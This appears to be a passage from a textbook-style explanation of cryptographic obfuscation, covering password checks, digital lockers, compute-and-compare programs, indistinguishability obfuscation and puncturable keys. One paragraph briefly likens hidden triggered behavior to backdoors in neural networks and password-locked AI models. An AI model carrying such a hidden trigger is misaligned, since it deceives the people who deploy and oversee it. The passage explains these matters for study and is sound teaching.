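Canetti wanted a real function that hides its input as well as a random oracle does. In his example, Alice wants to print a short string next to a newspaper puzzle so that readers who have solved it can confirm their answer, while the others learn nothing. Ideally, the string would reveal no more than readers could learn by phoning the editor as often as they liked, proposing a solution and hearing only "right" or "wrong". A one-way function is not enough, because it may reveal half the bits of its input and still be hard to invert. No deterministic function works, since $f(x)$ is itself information about $x$.

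His construction takes a large prime $p$ for which $(p-1)/2$ is also prime, and a hash function $h$ for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Alice picks a random $r$ and prints

$$a=r^2 \bmod p,\qquad b=a^{h(x)} \bmod p.$$

A reader with a proposed solution $z$ checks whether $a^{h(z)}$ equals $b$. The proof needs a stronger form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption. The ordinary form is that someone who sees $g^u$ and $g^v$ for random $u$ and $v$ cannot tell $g^{uv}$ from a random element. Canetti assumed that this still holds when one exponent comes from any distribution in which no single value is too likely.

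Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, started from a permutation $\pi$ of the $n$-bit strings that is extremely hard to invert. The obfuscator picks $3n$ random strings $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{3n}$ and stores them with the bits

$$\langle x,\tau_1\rangle,\ \langle \pi(x),\tau_2\rangle,\ \dots,\ \langle \pi^{3n-1}(x),\tau_{3n}\rangle,$$

where $x$ is the password, $\pi^{i}$ means applying $\pi$ $i$ times, and $\langle u,\tau\rangle$ is 1 if $u$ and $\tau$ have an odd number of 1s in common positions. To test a guess, the program recomputes the bits. A wrong guess matches each one with probability one half. For a 128-bit password there are 384 of them, so a given wrong guess passes with probability $2^{-384}$.

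Ordinary one-wayness allows an efficient attacker to invert $\pi$ on $2^{n/2}$ of the $2^n$ inputs, because that is a negligible fraction. Wee had to assume that an efficient attacker can invert it on only polynomially many, which is barely better than guessing. He stressed that he was not defending this assumption as reasonable, but showed that something like it is necessary. The obfuscated check is a circuit that outputs 1 only on the password, so an attacker who could find an input that makes a circuit output 1 clearly faster than by trying every input could also find the password faster than queries allow.

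Both constructions meet a slightly weaker definition than the one from 2001, in which the simulator may grow as it is required to imitate the attacker more accurately. The 2001 theorem rules out general obfuscation under this definition too. Canetti and Dakdouk, in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, observed that the weaker definition would allow an obfuscator that completely exposes a polynomial number of passwords. A password chosen at random from $2^{128}$ possibilities has almost no chance of being one of them, but a password that a person picks might be. If the owner can promise that passwords come from a distribution with a lot of randomness, much milder assumptions are enough. Wee describes constructions for this case that need only a standard collision-resistant hash function.

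### How long guessing takes

These proofs do not stop Axel from guessing passwords. The virtual black-box definition lets the simulator query the check, so it allows an attacker to learn whatever he can by trying passwords. A bank's machine can limit guesses by keeping the card after three wrong PINs, but a program on Axel's own computer cannot enforce such a limit, because he can restore an earlier copy or run a thousand copies side by side.

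How much protection is left depends on how many values the secret could have and how fast Axel can test them. The password-security company Specops measured 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card made for gaming. CyberInsider's *Argon2 algorithm dramatically slows password cracking by high end GPUs* reports a Specops test on a system about eight times as fast, which managed 221 billion. The same system computed only 490 hashes a second with Argon2id, a hash function that its designers made slow on purpose. At those rates, trying every possibility takes:

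| Secret | Possibilities | SHA-256, 221 billion guesses a second | Argon2id, 490 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit PIN | $10^4$ | 45 billionths of a second | 20 seconds |
| 40 random bits | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 5 seconds | 71 years |
| 128 random bits | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $5\times10^{19}$ years | $2\times10^{28}$ years |

An attacker who tries every four-digit PIN in turn will find the right one after about 5,000 guesses on average. No obfuscator can protect the PIN, because its check is a learnable function, meaning that 10,000 queries reveal everything about it.

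The choice of hash function matters only for the 40-bit secret. SecurityBrief mentions rental prices of around five dollars an hour for machines with 8 to 16 of these cards. At that price, the SHA-256 search costs less than a cent and the Argon2id search about three million dollars. Axel could finish the Argon2id search in under a month by renting a thousand machines. Slowing each guess by a factor of 451 million gives about as much protection as adding 29 random bits to the secret, but the extra bits don't make the legitimate user wait. However, people choose memorable passwords, so a 12-character password may have far less randomness than its length suggests.

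### Many passwords in one program

Lynn and colleagues used salted checks to build a form of access control closer to what a large organization needs. Their example was a government whose records are open to people with different combinations of credentials, so that the co-chair of one subcommittee and the secretary of an unrelated working group might both be entitled to the same document. They modeled this as a graph in which each node holds a secret and each edge has a password. A user starts at a fixed node and can move along an edge only by supplying its password. Someone who holds the program should learn nothing about the graph beyond the parts she has reached.

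Lynn and colleagues gave every node a random key. A user who presents her current node's key and the password of an outgoing edge receives the next node's secret and key. This scheme needs only one salted check per edge, whereas a separate check for every valid sequence of passwords could require exponentially many. A user can't skip ahead, because she can get a node's key only by arriving from a node whose key she already has.

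The design offers little protection if the passwords are easy to guess. Suppose five edges lead to a document and Axel has narrowed each password down to 10,000 candidates. There are $10^{20}$ combinations, but he needs at most 50,000 guesses because each correct password gives him a new key, so he can crack the edges one at a time. Lynn and colleagues proposed a second construction that tests the passwords together and doesn't reveal that any of them is right until he enters a complete valid set. However, it makes the pattern of acceptable combinations public, whereas the first construction hid the shape of the graph.

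### Encrypting what the password unlocks

The check described so far outputs a single bit, and Axel can often do without it. Suppose Doris ships a program with an advanced feature that runs only if the check outputs 1. Even if she hides the password perfectly, Axel can still edit out the test, as with the license check in the opening section. The virtual black-box guarantee protects the password but not the readable code next to the check. Openwall's *OffensiveCon2024 Password Cracking* (2024), a set of slides about guessing tools, lists bypassing the check among the alternatives that may work best when they work.

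Doris can prevent this by leaving the feature out of the program in readable form and storing an encrypted copy, with a key that comes from the password. Formally, this is a point function with a longer output, which releases a message $\beta$ on input $\alpha$. Lynn and colleagues obfuscated it by splitting the output of the random oracle into two parts, $R_1$ and $R_2$. With a salt $\psi$, the program stores

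$$\psi,\qquad a=R_1(\psi,\alpha),\qquad c=\beta\oplus R_2(\psi,\alpha).$$

On input $x$, the program compares $R_1(\psi,x)$ with $a$. If they match, it outputs $c\oplus R_2(\psi,x)$, which is the message $\beta$. If Axel deletes the comparison and runs the program with a wrong password, he gets random bits. The message can be a document, a block of code or the key to a much larger encrypted file.

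Canetti and Dakdouk called such an object a digital locker and gave the Firefox password manager as an example, since it locks a user's website logins under one master password. They also showed how to build a locker from yes/no checks alone. The first check accepts $\alpha$. Each bit of the message then has its own check, which accepts $\alpha$ if the bit is 1 and some unrelated random string if it is 0. Anyone with $\alpha$ can read the message by running all the checks, of which there are 1,001 for a 1,000-bit message. The locker is secure only if the checks remain secure when published together, which the definition does not guarantee. Canetti and Dakdouk constructed an obfuscator that satisfies the definition for a single check but reveals the password to anyone who collects about $n\log n$ obfuscations of the same $n$-bit check.

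A locker also keeps a dormant behavior secret. Nobody without the trigger can find out what the encrypted code does, although anyone can see that the program contains an encrypted block and how large it is. Backdoors with secret triggers in neural networks need other techniques. A locker restricts only people who have never had the secret. A paying customer has to receive the password, and can then decrypt the feature once and post it for everybody. An AI model trained to respond to a password is more like Doris's first version, because its owner publishes all the weights in usable form.

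### Programs that nearly always output 0

Random password checks belong to a larger class, which Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, in *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions*, defined precisely. A family of circuits is evasive if there is a negligible function $\mu$ such that, for every $n$-bit input $x$,

$$\Pr_{C}[C(x)=1]\le\mu(n),$$

where the probability is over a random choice of $C$ from the family. Whatever input one fixes in advance, a random member almost certainly outputs 0 on it. Checks for a random $n$-bit password are evasive, with $\mu(n)=2^{-n}$. So, in their example, is a security patch that tests whether an input would trigger a newly found flaw, provided that nobody without the patch could find such an input.

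Oracle access to an evasive program reveals almost nothing about it, because the answer is always 0. The University of Toronto lecture notes point out that the simulator can therefore do without its oracle. This means that obfuscated programs from the same evasive family must all look the same to an attacker.

The natural goal for the patch is to prevent anyone from using the obfuscated program to find an input it flags. Virtual black-box security does not guarantee this. It limits which yes-or-no questions an attacker can answer about the program, and if a program flags a huge number of inputs, knowing one of them may not answer any such question. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues proved that virtual black-box security does achieve the goal when each program flags only polynomially many inputs. They also showed that some evasive families of circuits have no virtual black-box obfuscator in the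 original sense, where security has to hold for every member of the family.

### Compute, then compare

In 2017 two groups independently found a large part of the evasive class that can be obfuscated. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, considered programs built from any efficiently computable function $f$ and a target value $y$:

$$CC[f,y](x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

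A second version releases a message $z$ when $f(x)=y$. Goyal, Koppula and Waters arrived at essentially the same construction in *Lockable Obfuscation* and called the target $y$ a lock. A password check is the case where $f$ returns its input unchanged. If $f$ selects certain bits of the input, the program tests those bits against a secret pattern and ignores the rest. If $f$ decrypts the input with a secret key, the program checks whether a ciphertext contains $y$. The 2020 quantum impossibility proof required hiding this kind of test.

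The obfuscated program hides $f$ as well as $y$ and $z$. Its security depends on the hardness of learning with errors, the noisy linear equations problem from the previous section, which cryptographers have studied far more than the special assumptions of Canetti and Wee. The guarantee applies to randomly chosen programs, provided that someone who knows $f$ still cannot predict $y$. Goyal and colleagues make the lock uniformly random and independent of everything else, and their simulator receives only the sizes of the program and the message.

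The construction starts by writing each output bit of $f$ as a branching program, a grid of points with a fixed number of rows. At each column the program reads one input bit and moves to the next column along one of two sets of arrows, and the point where it ends up gives the output bit. The obfuscator assigns a random matrix $A$ to every point. For each column $i$ and each bit value $b$, it publishes a matrix $C_{i,b}$ with small entries such that

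$$A\,C_{i,b}\approx S_{i,b}\,A'$$

for every arrow from a point with matrix $A$ to a point with matrix $A'$. The matrix $S_{i,b}$ is small and secret, and the sign $\approx$ allows for small errors. To run the program, one starts with the first point's matrix and multiplies by the $C$ matrices that belong to one's input. The result is roughly a product of secret matrices times the matrix of the end point.

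Each output bit $k$ has two possible end points, with matrices $A^{(k)}_0$ and $A^{(k)}_1$. The obfuscator picks these so that the ones that spell out the target add up to zero. For a three-bit target 101, that means

$$A^{(1)}_1+A^{(2)}_0+A^{(3)}_1=0.$$

The user adds up the results for all the output bits. If $f(x)=y$, the large terms cancel and only the small errors remain, so the program outputs 1 when the sum is small. For any other value of $f(x)$, the large terms do not cancel.

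The security proof in the University of Toronto notes works backwards from the end matrices. Someone who cannot predict $y$ does not know which of these matrices cancel, so they all look random to him. Learning with errors then implies that the products in the last column look random too, so the proof can replace that column's $C$ matrices with random small ones. It repeats this for each column until nothing in the published program depends on $f$ or $y$. Branching programs of reasonable size can express only fairly shallow circuits, so both groups use homomorphic encryption to extend the result to all circuits.

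Goyal and colleagues describe a use in encrypted email. In attribute-based encryption, a message carries attributes such as its sender, time and subject, and each key opens only messages whose attributes satisfy that key's rule. Most such systems leave the attributes readable. To hide them, the sender picks a random lock and encrypts it under the attributes. She then writes a program that tries to decrypt the lock with a user's key. She sends a lockable obfuscation of this program with her message inside. If the attributes satisfy the key's rule, the program recovers the lock and releases the message. Users without a matching key learn neither the message nor the attributes.

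The condition on $y$ keeps these results consistent with the 2001 theorem. Without it, any program $f$ with a yes/no output could be written as $CC[f,1]$, and obfuscating every such program is impossible. Each of the two programs from the counterexample satisfies the condition on its own, since $C$ is a password check with a message and $D$ compares the result of a computation with the random string $\beta$. Doris could safely publish an obfuscation of either one alone. Wichs and Zirdelis allow the attacker to have extra information as long as $y$ stays unpredictable. Once Axel holds both programs, it is no longer unpredictable, because the function inside $D$ contains $\alpha$ and the obfuscated $C$ turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$.

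Wichs and Zirdelis concede that it may seem strange to preserve the behavior of a program that outputs 0 on every input its users can think of. They answer that some users may be able to predict $y$ while others cannot. The program is useful to those who can, though it hides nothing from them, and for everyone else it is secure and always outputs 0. This does not help with the traders' algorithm, which has to give useful answers to the same customers it is hidden from. If the traders put it in a locker, a customer would need the password to run it, and with the password she could also read it.

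## Indistinguishability obfuscation and what it guarantees

For programs like the traders' algorithm, cryptographers mostly work with indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker guarantee than virtual black-box obfuscation. Barak and colleagues proposed it in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. It compares two programs with each other instead of comparing code with oracle access.

Waters and Sahai, in *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, illustrate the idea with two lines of arithmetic:

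$$a(b+c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad ab+ac.$$

The two formulas always give the same result, but anyone who reads the code can see which one Doris chose. An indistinguishability obfuscator has to hide that choice from anyone who sees the obfuscated program.

Like a virtual black-box obfuscator, an indistinguishability obfuscator $iO$ must preserve the function and may enlarge the circuit only polynomially. The security condition is that for every efficient attacker $A$ there is a negligible function $\alpha$ such that, for all circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ of the same size $k$ that compute the same function,

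$$\bigl|\Pr[A(iO(C_1))=1]-\Pr[A(iO(C_2))=1]\bigr|\le\alpha(k).$$

The circuits must have equal size because the length of the obfuscated program could otherwise reveal which one was obfuscated. The formula $a(b+c)$ uses one multiplication and $ab+ac$ uses two, so Doris would first pad the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing.

Every virtual black-box obfuscator meets this condition. Two equivalent circuits of equal size give the simulator the same answers, so it behaves the same way with both. The attacker's behavior differs only negligibly from the simulator's, so it also differs only negligibly between the two circuits. The converse is false. The 2001 theorem does not rule out iO, because its attack distinguishes a password check from a program that always outputs zeros, and those two programs compute different functions.

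### An obfuscator that keeps no secrets

An indistinguishability obfuscator certainly exists if running time does not matter. A construction by Barak and colleagues goes through all circuits of the same size as $C$ in dictionary order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It gives the same output for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so their obfuscations cannot be told apart. The search is hopeless in practice, because even with ten inputs and twenty gates there are about $6\times10^{50}$ ways to wire a circuit.

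The search would be efficient if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Deciding whether two circuits differ is such a problem, because it is easy to check that they disagree on a given input. If P = NP, the obfuscator could therefore test equivalence quickly. Deciding whether some equivalent circuit begins with given bits would then also be a problem with easily checked solutions, so the obfuscator could find the first equivalent circuit one bit at a time.

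But if P = NP, Axel can find the password in any password check, since a password is also easy to check. For the same reason, he can invert any function that is easy to compute, so one-way functions and most of cryptography don't exist. The dictionary obfuscator would still satisfy the definition perfectly. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, but the example shows that iO alone guarantees very little. Its applications therefore assume one-way functions as well.

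The extra assumption, which is mild, is that no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, can decide whether a given circuit ever outputs 1. Let $Z$ be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let $f(r)$ be the result of obfuscating $Z$ when the obfuscator's random choices are $r$. Someone who could invert $f$ could test any circuit $C$ of the same size by obfuscating $C$ and looking for an $r$ that produces the same result from $Z$. If $C$ always outputs 0, its obfuscation is indistinguishable from an obfuscation of $Z$, so the search succeeds about as often as it does for $Z$ itself. If $C$ ever outputs 1, no such $r$ exists, because the obfuscator preserves the function. Inverting $f$ is therefore as hard as the original problem, so $f$ is a one-way function.

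### As good as any other obfuscator

Barak and colleagues also showed that if a program is padded enough, iO hides everything about it that any other obfuscator could hide, which is a reason to take the definition seriously. Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum later studied this property under the name best-possible obfuscation.

The proof is short. Let $O$ be any other obfuscator, including one that nobody has invented yet, and suppose that it turns circuits of size $k$ into circuits of size $q(k)$. Doris takes her circuit $C$ of size $k$ and adds useless gates until it also has size $q(k)$. The padded circuit $\mathrm{Pad}(C)$ and the rival's output $O(C)$ now have the same size and compute the same function, so

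$$iO(\mathrm{Pad}(C))\approx iO(O(C)),$$

where $\approx$ means that no efficient attacker can tell the two apart. Anyone who holds $O(C)$ can produce the right-hand side by running $iO$ on it. The right-hand side therefore reveals nothing that $O(C)$ does not already reveal, and the same goes for the left-hand side, which is what Doris publishes.

In terms of attackers, let $A$ be any attack on Doris's program, and let $A'$ be the attack that first applies $iO$ to its input and then runs $A$. Then

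$$\bigl|\Pr[A(iO(\mathrm{Pad}(C)))=1]-\Pr[A'(O(C))=1]\bigr|\le\alpha(q(k)).$$

Any attack that works on Doris's program yields an attack $A'$ that works about equally well on the rival's. Doris only needs a limit on how much the rival's obfuscator $O$ enlarges programs. If it triples their size, she pads hers to three times its length. She doesn't have to run $O$ or know how it works. The argument needs an efficient $iO$ because $A'$ has to run it, so the dictionary obfuscator would not work.

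For example, suppose Doris writes a naive password check that compares the input with a password stored in the clear, then pads it and applies iO. Wee's check from the previous section accepts a given wrong 128-bit password with probability $2^{-384}$, so the chance that it accepts any wrong password at all is below $2^{-256}$. Wee's check therefore almost certainly computes the same function as Doris's. Under Wee's assumption, her padded and obfuscated program is just as secure as Wee's check, even if she doesn't know Wee's construction.

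This also applies to the traders' algorithm. iO may not hide it, but if iO fails, so does every other obfuscator whose output is no larger than their padded program.

### What equivalent programs have in common

iO hides which of many equivalent programs Doris started from. Details that vary among those programs disappear, such as comments, the order of independent steps and the choice between two sorting methods. But anything that Axel could work out from every one of the programs may still be visible after obfuscation. In the 2001 family, he can reconstruct the source from any equivalent program, so iO reveals the source as well.

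iO can even work against the seller. Suppose Doris hides a watermark in each copy without changing what the program computes. If Axel runs iO on his copy, the result is indistinguishable from an obfuscation of the unmarked program padded to the same length. Doris's detector should find no mark in the obfuscated unmarked program, so if it still found one in Axel's version, it would distinguish the two, which iO rules out. Barak and colleagues concluded that efficient iO cannot coexist with even a very weak watermark of this type, one that a pirate only occasionally fails to remove. The argument doesn't apply to a watermark that changes the output on a secret input, because the marked and unmarked programs then compute different functions.

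iO hides a secret key $K$ in Doris's program if there is an equivalent program of the same size from which nobody can compute $K$. An attacker who could extract $K$ from her obfuscated program would fail on the obfuscation of the other, and could therefore tell the two apart, which iO rules out. Doris has to prove that the other program exists, but she doesn't have to publish it. For many useful programs, such as one that encrypts with a fixed key, no such alternative is known. Similarly, the traders would need a different program that makes exactly the same trades without revealing their method. If the method is the only compact way to compute the trades, the definition gives them no protection.

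The guarantee also doesn't cover two programs that compute different functions, even if they differ on only one input that nobody can find. Barak and colleagues proposed a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, for such cases. It requires that anyone who can tell the obfuscations of two programs apart can also find an input on which the programs differ. The best-possible argument applies here too, so if any obfuscator achieves this, iO with enough padding essentially does as well.

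### Puncturing a key

With the method of Waters and Sahai, Doris avoids the difficulty by proving only that one value computed with $K$ is hidden, rather than $K$ as a whole. To do this, she needs an equivalent program that does not contain that value. Their slides call this technique punctured programming and describe it as surgically removing key elements without changing the program's input and output.

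The main tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function. This is a pseudorandom function $F_K$ whose owner can take any input $x^*$ and make a punctured key $K\{x^*\}$ with two properties:

- The punctured key gives the correct value $F_K(x)$ for every $x$ other than $x^*$.
- An efficient attacker who holds the punctured key cannot distinguish $F_K(x^*)$ from a random string.

A construction that Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in 1986 turned out to have both properties. It starts from a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a random 128-bit seed into 256 bits that look random. Call the two halves of the output $G_0(s)$ and $G_1(s)$. They become the seeds at the left and right children of $s$ in a tree with $K$ at its root. To compute $F_K(101)$, start at $K$ and go right, left, right:

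$$F_K(101)=G_1(G_0(G_1(K))).$$

To puncture the key at 101, Doris hands out the seeds just off this path, at positions 0, 11 and 100. The seed at 0 yields the values for the four inputs that begin with 0, the seed at 11 yields those for 110 and 111, and the seed at 100 is itself the value for 100. Only the value for 101 is missing. It looks random because the two halves of each output of $G$ look like independent random strings, so knowing the seeds beside the path gives no useful information about the seeds on it. A punctured key for 256-bit inputs contains 256 seeds and takes up four kilobytes. A punctured key does reveal which input Doris removed.

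### From private-key to public-key encryption

With this tool, iO can do what Diffie and Hellman wanted from their "one-way compiler", at least for a suitably chosen encryption scheme. Doris and her correspondents could share a key $K$ and encrypt a 128-bit message $m$ as follows. The sender picks a random 128-bit string $r$, computes $t=G(r)$ and sends

$$(t,\ F_K(t)\oplus m).$$

Anyone with $K$ can compute $F_K(t)$ from $t$ and recover the message. To turn this scheme into public-key encryption, Doris writes a program $P_K$ that contains $K$ and computes the ciphertext from $m$ and $r$. She publishes $iO(P_K)$ as her public key and keeps $K$ for decryption.

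The program has to take $r$ as input and compute $t$ itself. If it accepted $t$ directly, Axel could copy $t$ from someone else's ciphertext, run the program on it with an all-zero message to get $F_K(t)$, and use that to decrypt the ciphertext.

In the standard test of security, Axel receives the public key and chooses two messages, $m_0$ and $m_1$. Doris flips a coin to pick one and sends him its encryption, and he has to guess which message it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker is right noticeably more than half the time. The proof changes this test step by step until what Axel sees contains no information about the coin flip, and it shows that each change barely affects his success rate.

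1. *The real game.* Axel holds $iO(P_K)$ and receives the ciphertext $(t^*,\ F_K(t^*)\oplus m_b)$, where $t^*=G(r^*)$ for a random $r^*$ and $b$ is the result of the coin flip.

2. *A random $t^*$.* Doris now chooses $t^*$ at random from all 256-bit strings instead of computing it with $G$. Axel never sees $r^*$, so if his success rate changed noticeably, his attack would distinguish outputs of $G$ from random strings. The generator has at most $2^{128}$ outputs among $2^{256}$ strings, so the new $t^*$ is one of them with probability at most $2^{-128}$.

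3. *A punctured program.* Doris picks $t^*$ before she publishes anything and replaces $K$ in the program with the punctured key $K\{t^*\}$. Almost certainly, no input $r$ makes the program compute $F_K(t^*)$, because $t^*$ is not an output of $G$. The program with the punctured key therefore computes exactly the same function as $P_K$. After padding, the two have equal size, and iO guarantees that Axel cannot tell which one Doris obfuscated.

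4. *A random mask.* Doris replaces $F_K(t^*)$ in the ciphertext with a random string $u$. Everything else Axel holds comes from the punctured key, and with that key alone he cannot distinguish $F_K(t^*)$ from a random string.

Axel now sees $t^*$ and $u\oplus m_b$. Since $u$ is random and appears nowhere else, $u\oplus m_b$ is random whichever message Doris chose, so Axel guesses correctly exactly half the time. Each change moved his success rate by at most a negligible amount, so in the real game he guesses correctly with probability at most negligibly above one half.

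The program that Doris publishes contains the whole key $K$, and the punctured program appears only in the proof. The proof shows that the public key doesn't help anyone read a new ciphertext. Axel therefore can't recover all of $K$, since he could use it to decrypt, but the proof doesn't show that every fact about $K$ stays hidden.

This does not conflict with the encryption schemes from 2001 that leak their keys to anyone who holds a program that implements them. iO would not protect those schemes, and Doris chose her private-key scheme to survive puncturing. Starting from iO and one-way functions, Waters and Sahai built short digital signatures, noninteractive zero-knowledge proofs and several other cryptographic tools. They proposed that most of cryptography could follow from iO.

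### Attackers who already know something

In 2005, Goldwasser and Kalai gave reasons to doubt that ordinary cryptographic programs could satisfy the virtual black-box definition. The later success of puncturing might suggest that they could, since the only known counterexamples were contrived. But Goldwasser and Kalai pointed out that an attacker in any realistic use of obfuscation already has some other information, which they modeled as an auxiliary input $z$. The simulator also receives $z$ and must still do as well as the attacker.

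In one of Goldwasser and Kalai's examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another that decrypts only her messages about recruiting. The two programs contain the same key, so for anyone studying one, the other is an auxiliary input that depends on the hidden program. If Bob also works for Carol, whose programs use an unrelated key, Carol's programs are an auxiliary input independent of Alice's. Goldwasser and Kalai define security against independent auxiliary input by fixing that input, $z$, before choosing the program at random from its family.

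For independent auxiliary input, they proved that nobody can obfuscate certain "filter" programs, which compute a pseudorandom function, an encryption or a signature only for users who supply the solution to a puzzle. The puzzles come from the NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. For dependent auxiliary input, they proved that either nobody can obfuscate a simple program that releases one secret bit to whoever solves a public puzzle, or nobody can obfuscate any pseudorandom function or any of a broad range of encryption and signature programs.

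The results are more positive for password checks, which are point functions. Goldwasser and Kalai showed that every obfuscator for point functions remains secure when the attacker has independent auxiliary input. Canetti's construction also withstands dependent auxiliary input under his strengthened Diffie–Hellman assumption, but Goldwasser and Kalai thought Wee's was unlikely to.

### Pseudorandom functions under the same attack

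*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that if iO exists, virtual black-box obfuscation with auxiliary input is impossible for every family of circuits with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

Pseudo-entropy measures how unpredictable a function's outputs look to someone who can only query it. A function family has pseudo-entropy at least $p$ if there is a list $I$ of polynomially many inputs such that nobody with oracle access can tell when the function's answers on $I$ are replaced by random ones from a distribution in which no outcome has probability above $2^{-p}$. The pseudo-entropy is super-polynomial if this holds for every polynomial $p$, with a longer list where necessary. Pseudorandom functions qualify, since their answers on any list look completely random. So do secure encryption and signature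 programs that make their random choices by applying a secret pseudorandom function to the message.

Random answers almost never have a short description. Suppose Doris's obfuscated program is a million bits long and computes a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs. Let $I$ be a list of 1,000,128 inputs. There are at most $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs of that length, and each matches a list of random answers to the inputs in $I$ with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}128}$. The chance that any of them matches is therefore at most $2^{-128}$.

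Doris sold Axel a million-bit program that gives the right answers on all of $I$. Someone with only oracle access can query every input in $I$ but cannot compress the answers into so short a program, because doing so would let them distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one. The 2001 proof exploited a similar gap between having code and having answers, but the program itself had to contain a part that tested other programs. Here the auxiliary input does the testing, so the attack works on ordinary pseudorandom functions.

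For dependent auxiliary input, Bitansky and colleagues used witness encryption, which encrypts a bit under a puzzle. Anyone with a solution can decrypt, and if the puzzle has no solution, the ciphertext hides the bit. With iO, the ciphertext can be an obfuscated program that contains the bit and outputs it only when given a correct solution. If there is no solution, the program containing 0 and the program containing 1 both output nothing on every input. They are therefore equivalent, so iO hides which one was obfuscated.

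The auxiliary input is a secret bit encrypted under the puzzle "find a program of at most a million bits that gives these answers on $I$." Axel's copy of the program is a solution, so he can use it to decrypt the bit. A simulator can only query an oracle for the function. If the oracle's answers on $I$ were truly random, the puzzle would almost certainly have no solution and the bit would stay hidden. The simulator cannot distinguish the real answers from random ones, so it also fails to recover the bit with the real function.

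The encrypted bit can be any fact about Doris's program that queries do not reveal, such as the first bit of her key. Dependent auxiliary input can therefore expose anything she wanted to hide, but someone who can compute the hidden fact must first encrypt it, and ordinary software products do not come with such a ciphertext.

### An attack prepared in advance

The result for independent auxiliary input is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the extra string contains nothing about Doris's program. Someone picks a random key $s$ for a puncturable pseudorandom function $F_s$ with a one-bit output and writes a program that tests other programs:

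$$T_s(P)=F_s\bigl(P(x_1),P(x_2),\dots,P(x_t)\bigr),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the inputs on the list $I$ and $P$ may be at most a million bits long. The auxiliary input is $iO(T_s)$. Axel runs it on the program he bought from Doris and gets one bit. A simulator can obtain all $t$ answers by querying, but $T_s$ accepts only short programs and the simulator has none to give it.

To show that the simulator cannot get the bit in some other way, Bitansky and colleagues used a punctured key:

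1. Replace the answers on $I$ with a random list $Y$. The simulator can't tell the difference, so if it could predict the bit before, it can now predict $F_s(Y)$.
2. Replace $s$ inside the tester with a key punctured at $Y$. Almost certainly, no program of a million bits produces $Y$, so the tester never has to compute $F_s(Y)$. The two testers are therefore equivalent, and iO hides the replacement.
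3. Since the simulator now has only the punctured key to work with, $F_s(Y)$ looks random to it, and it can do no better than guess.

The 2014 theorem leaves open whether ordinary pseudorandom functions have obfuscators that meet the 2001 definition without auxiliary input. That definition allows a different simulator for each attacker. If Axel wrote the tester into his own attack program instead of receiving it as auxiliary input, a simulator for that program could have $s$ built in, query the answers and compute the bit itself. With auxiliary input, the simulator has to be fixed before the tester, so it cannot contain $s$.

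Bitansky and colleagues argued that such obfuscators would be less reassuring than they sound. They proved that security with auxiliary input is equivalent to having a universal simulator, a single algorithm that takes any attacker's code and imitates the attacker using only queries to the program. The two are equivalent because an auxiliary input can contain an attack's code and an attack can have an auxiliary input built into it. Without a universal simulator, a proof may show that a simulator exists for every attack but give no way to find it. Someone could then break the obfuscator in practice without anyone learning how to solve the hard problem its security was supposed to rest on.

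### Why the public key remains safe

Doris's public key is $iO(P_K)$, an obfuscated program built around a pseudorandom function, $F_K$. If iO exists, the 2014 theorem rules out virtual black-box obfuscation with auxiliary input for pseudorandom functions. The puncturing proof shows that $iO(P_K)$ is still a safe public key.

Both can be true because virtual black-box security protects far more than encryption requires. It has to hide every bit that queries do not reveal, including the bit that $T_s$ computes from a program for $F_K$. The puncturing proof protects only the value $F_K(t^*)$ that masks a new message. Running a tester like $T_s$ on the public key does not help Axel learn that value. Every step of the encryption proof still works if he holds an extra string chosen before Doris picked $K$.

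In both proofs, puncturing removes a value that the program never computes, whatever its input. The encryption program never computes its value because $t^*$ is not an output of $G$, and the tester never computes its value because no short program produces $Y$.

However, an auxiliary input that depends on $K$ can break the public key. Suppose someone who knows $K$ encrypts it bit by bit, so that anyone with a short program that agrees with $P_K$ on a long list of inputs can decrypt it, and then publishes the ciphertexts. Doris's public key is such a program, so anyone who downloads it can recover $K$ and read her mail. The encryption proof does not cover this case because it assumes that Axel sees nothing that depends on $K$ except the public key and the ciphertext he is attacking.

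## Attempts to build indistinguishability obfuscation, 2013 to 2026

Doris's public key from the previous section requires a real obfuscator. For twelve years after Barak and colleagues defined iO, nobody had an efficient candidate. Cryptographers have proposed dozens since 2013. Each relies on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard for attackers to solve, and several of those assumptions turned out to be false.

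### Multilinear maps

The first candidate, which Sanjam Garg and five coauthors published in 2013, turns a program into a product of matrices. Take two invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ for which $AB\neq BA$. The AND of two bits becomes

$$A^{x_1}B^{x_2}A^{-x_1}B^{-x_2}.$$

If either bit is 0, its two factors disappear, the other two cancel, and the product is the identity matrix. If both bits are 1, the product is $ABA^{-1}B^{-1}$, which is not the identity. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that nesting this trick with $5\times5$ matrices turns a circuit of depth $d$ into a product of at most $4^d$ matrices, which is about a million at depth 10. For each position in the product, Doris publishes one matrix for each value of an input bit, and Axel multiplies the ones that match his input.

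Publishing the matrices unchanged would reveal the program, so Doris puts a random matrix and its inverse between each pair of neighboring matrices. This scrambles the individual matrices but cancels in the full product. She then hides every entry with a multilinear map, a tool that lets anyone add hidden numbers, multiply them up to a fixed number of times, and test whether the final result is zero. Axel should learn only whether the full product is the identity.

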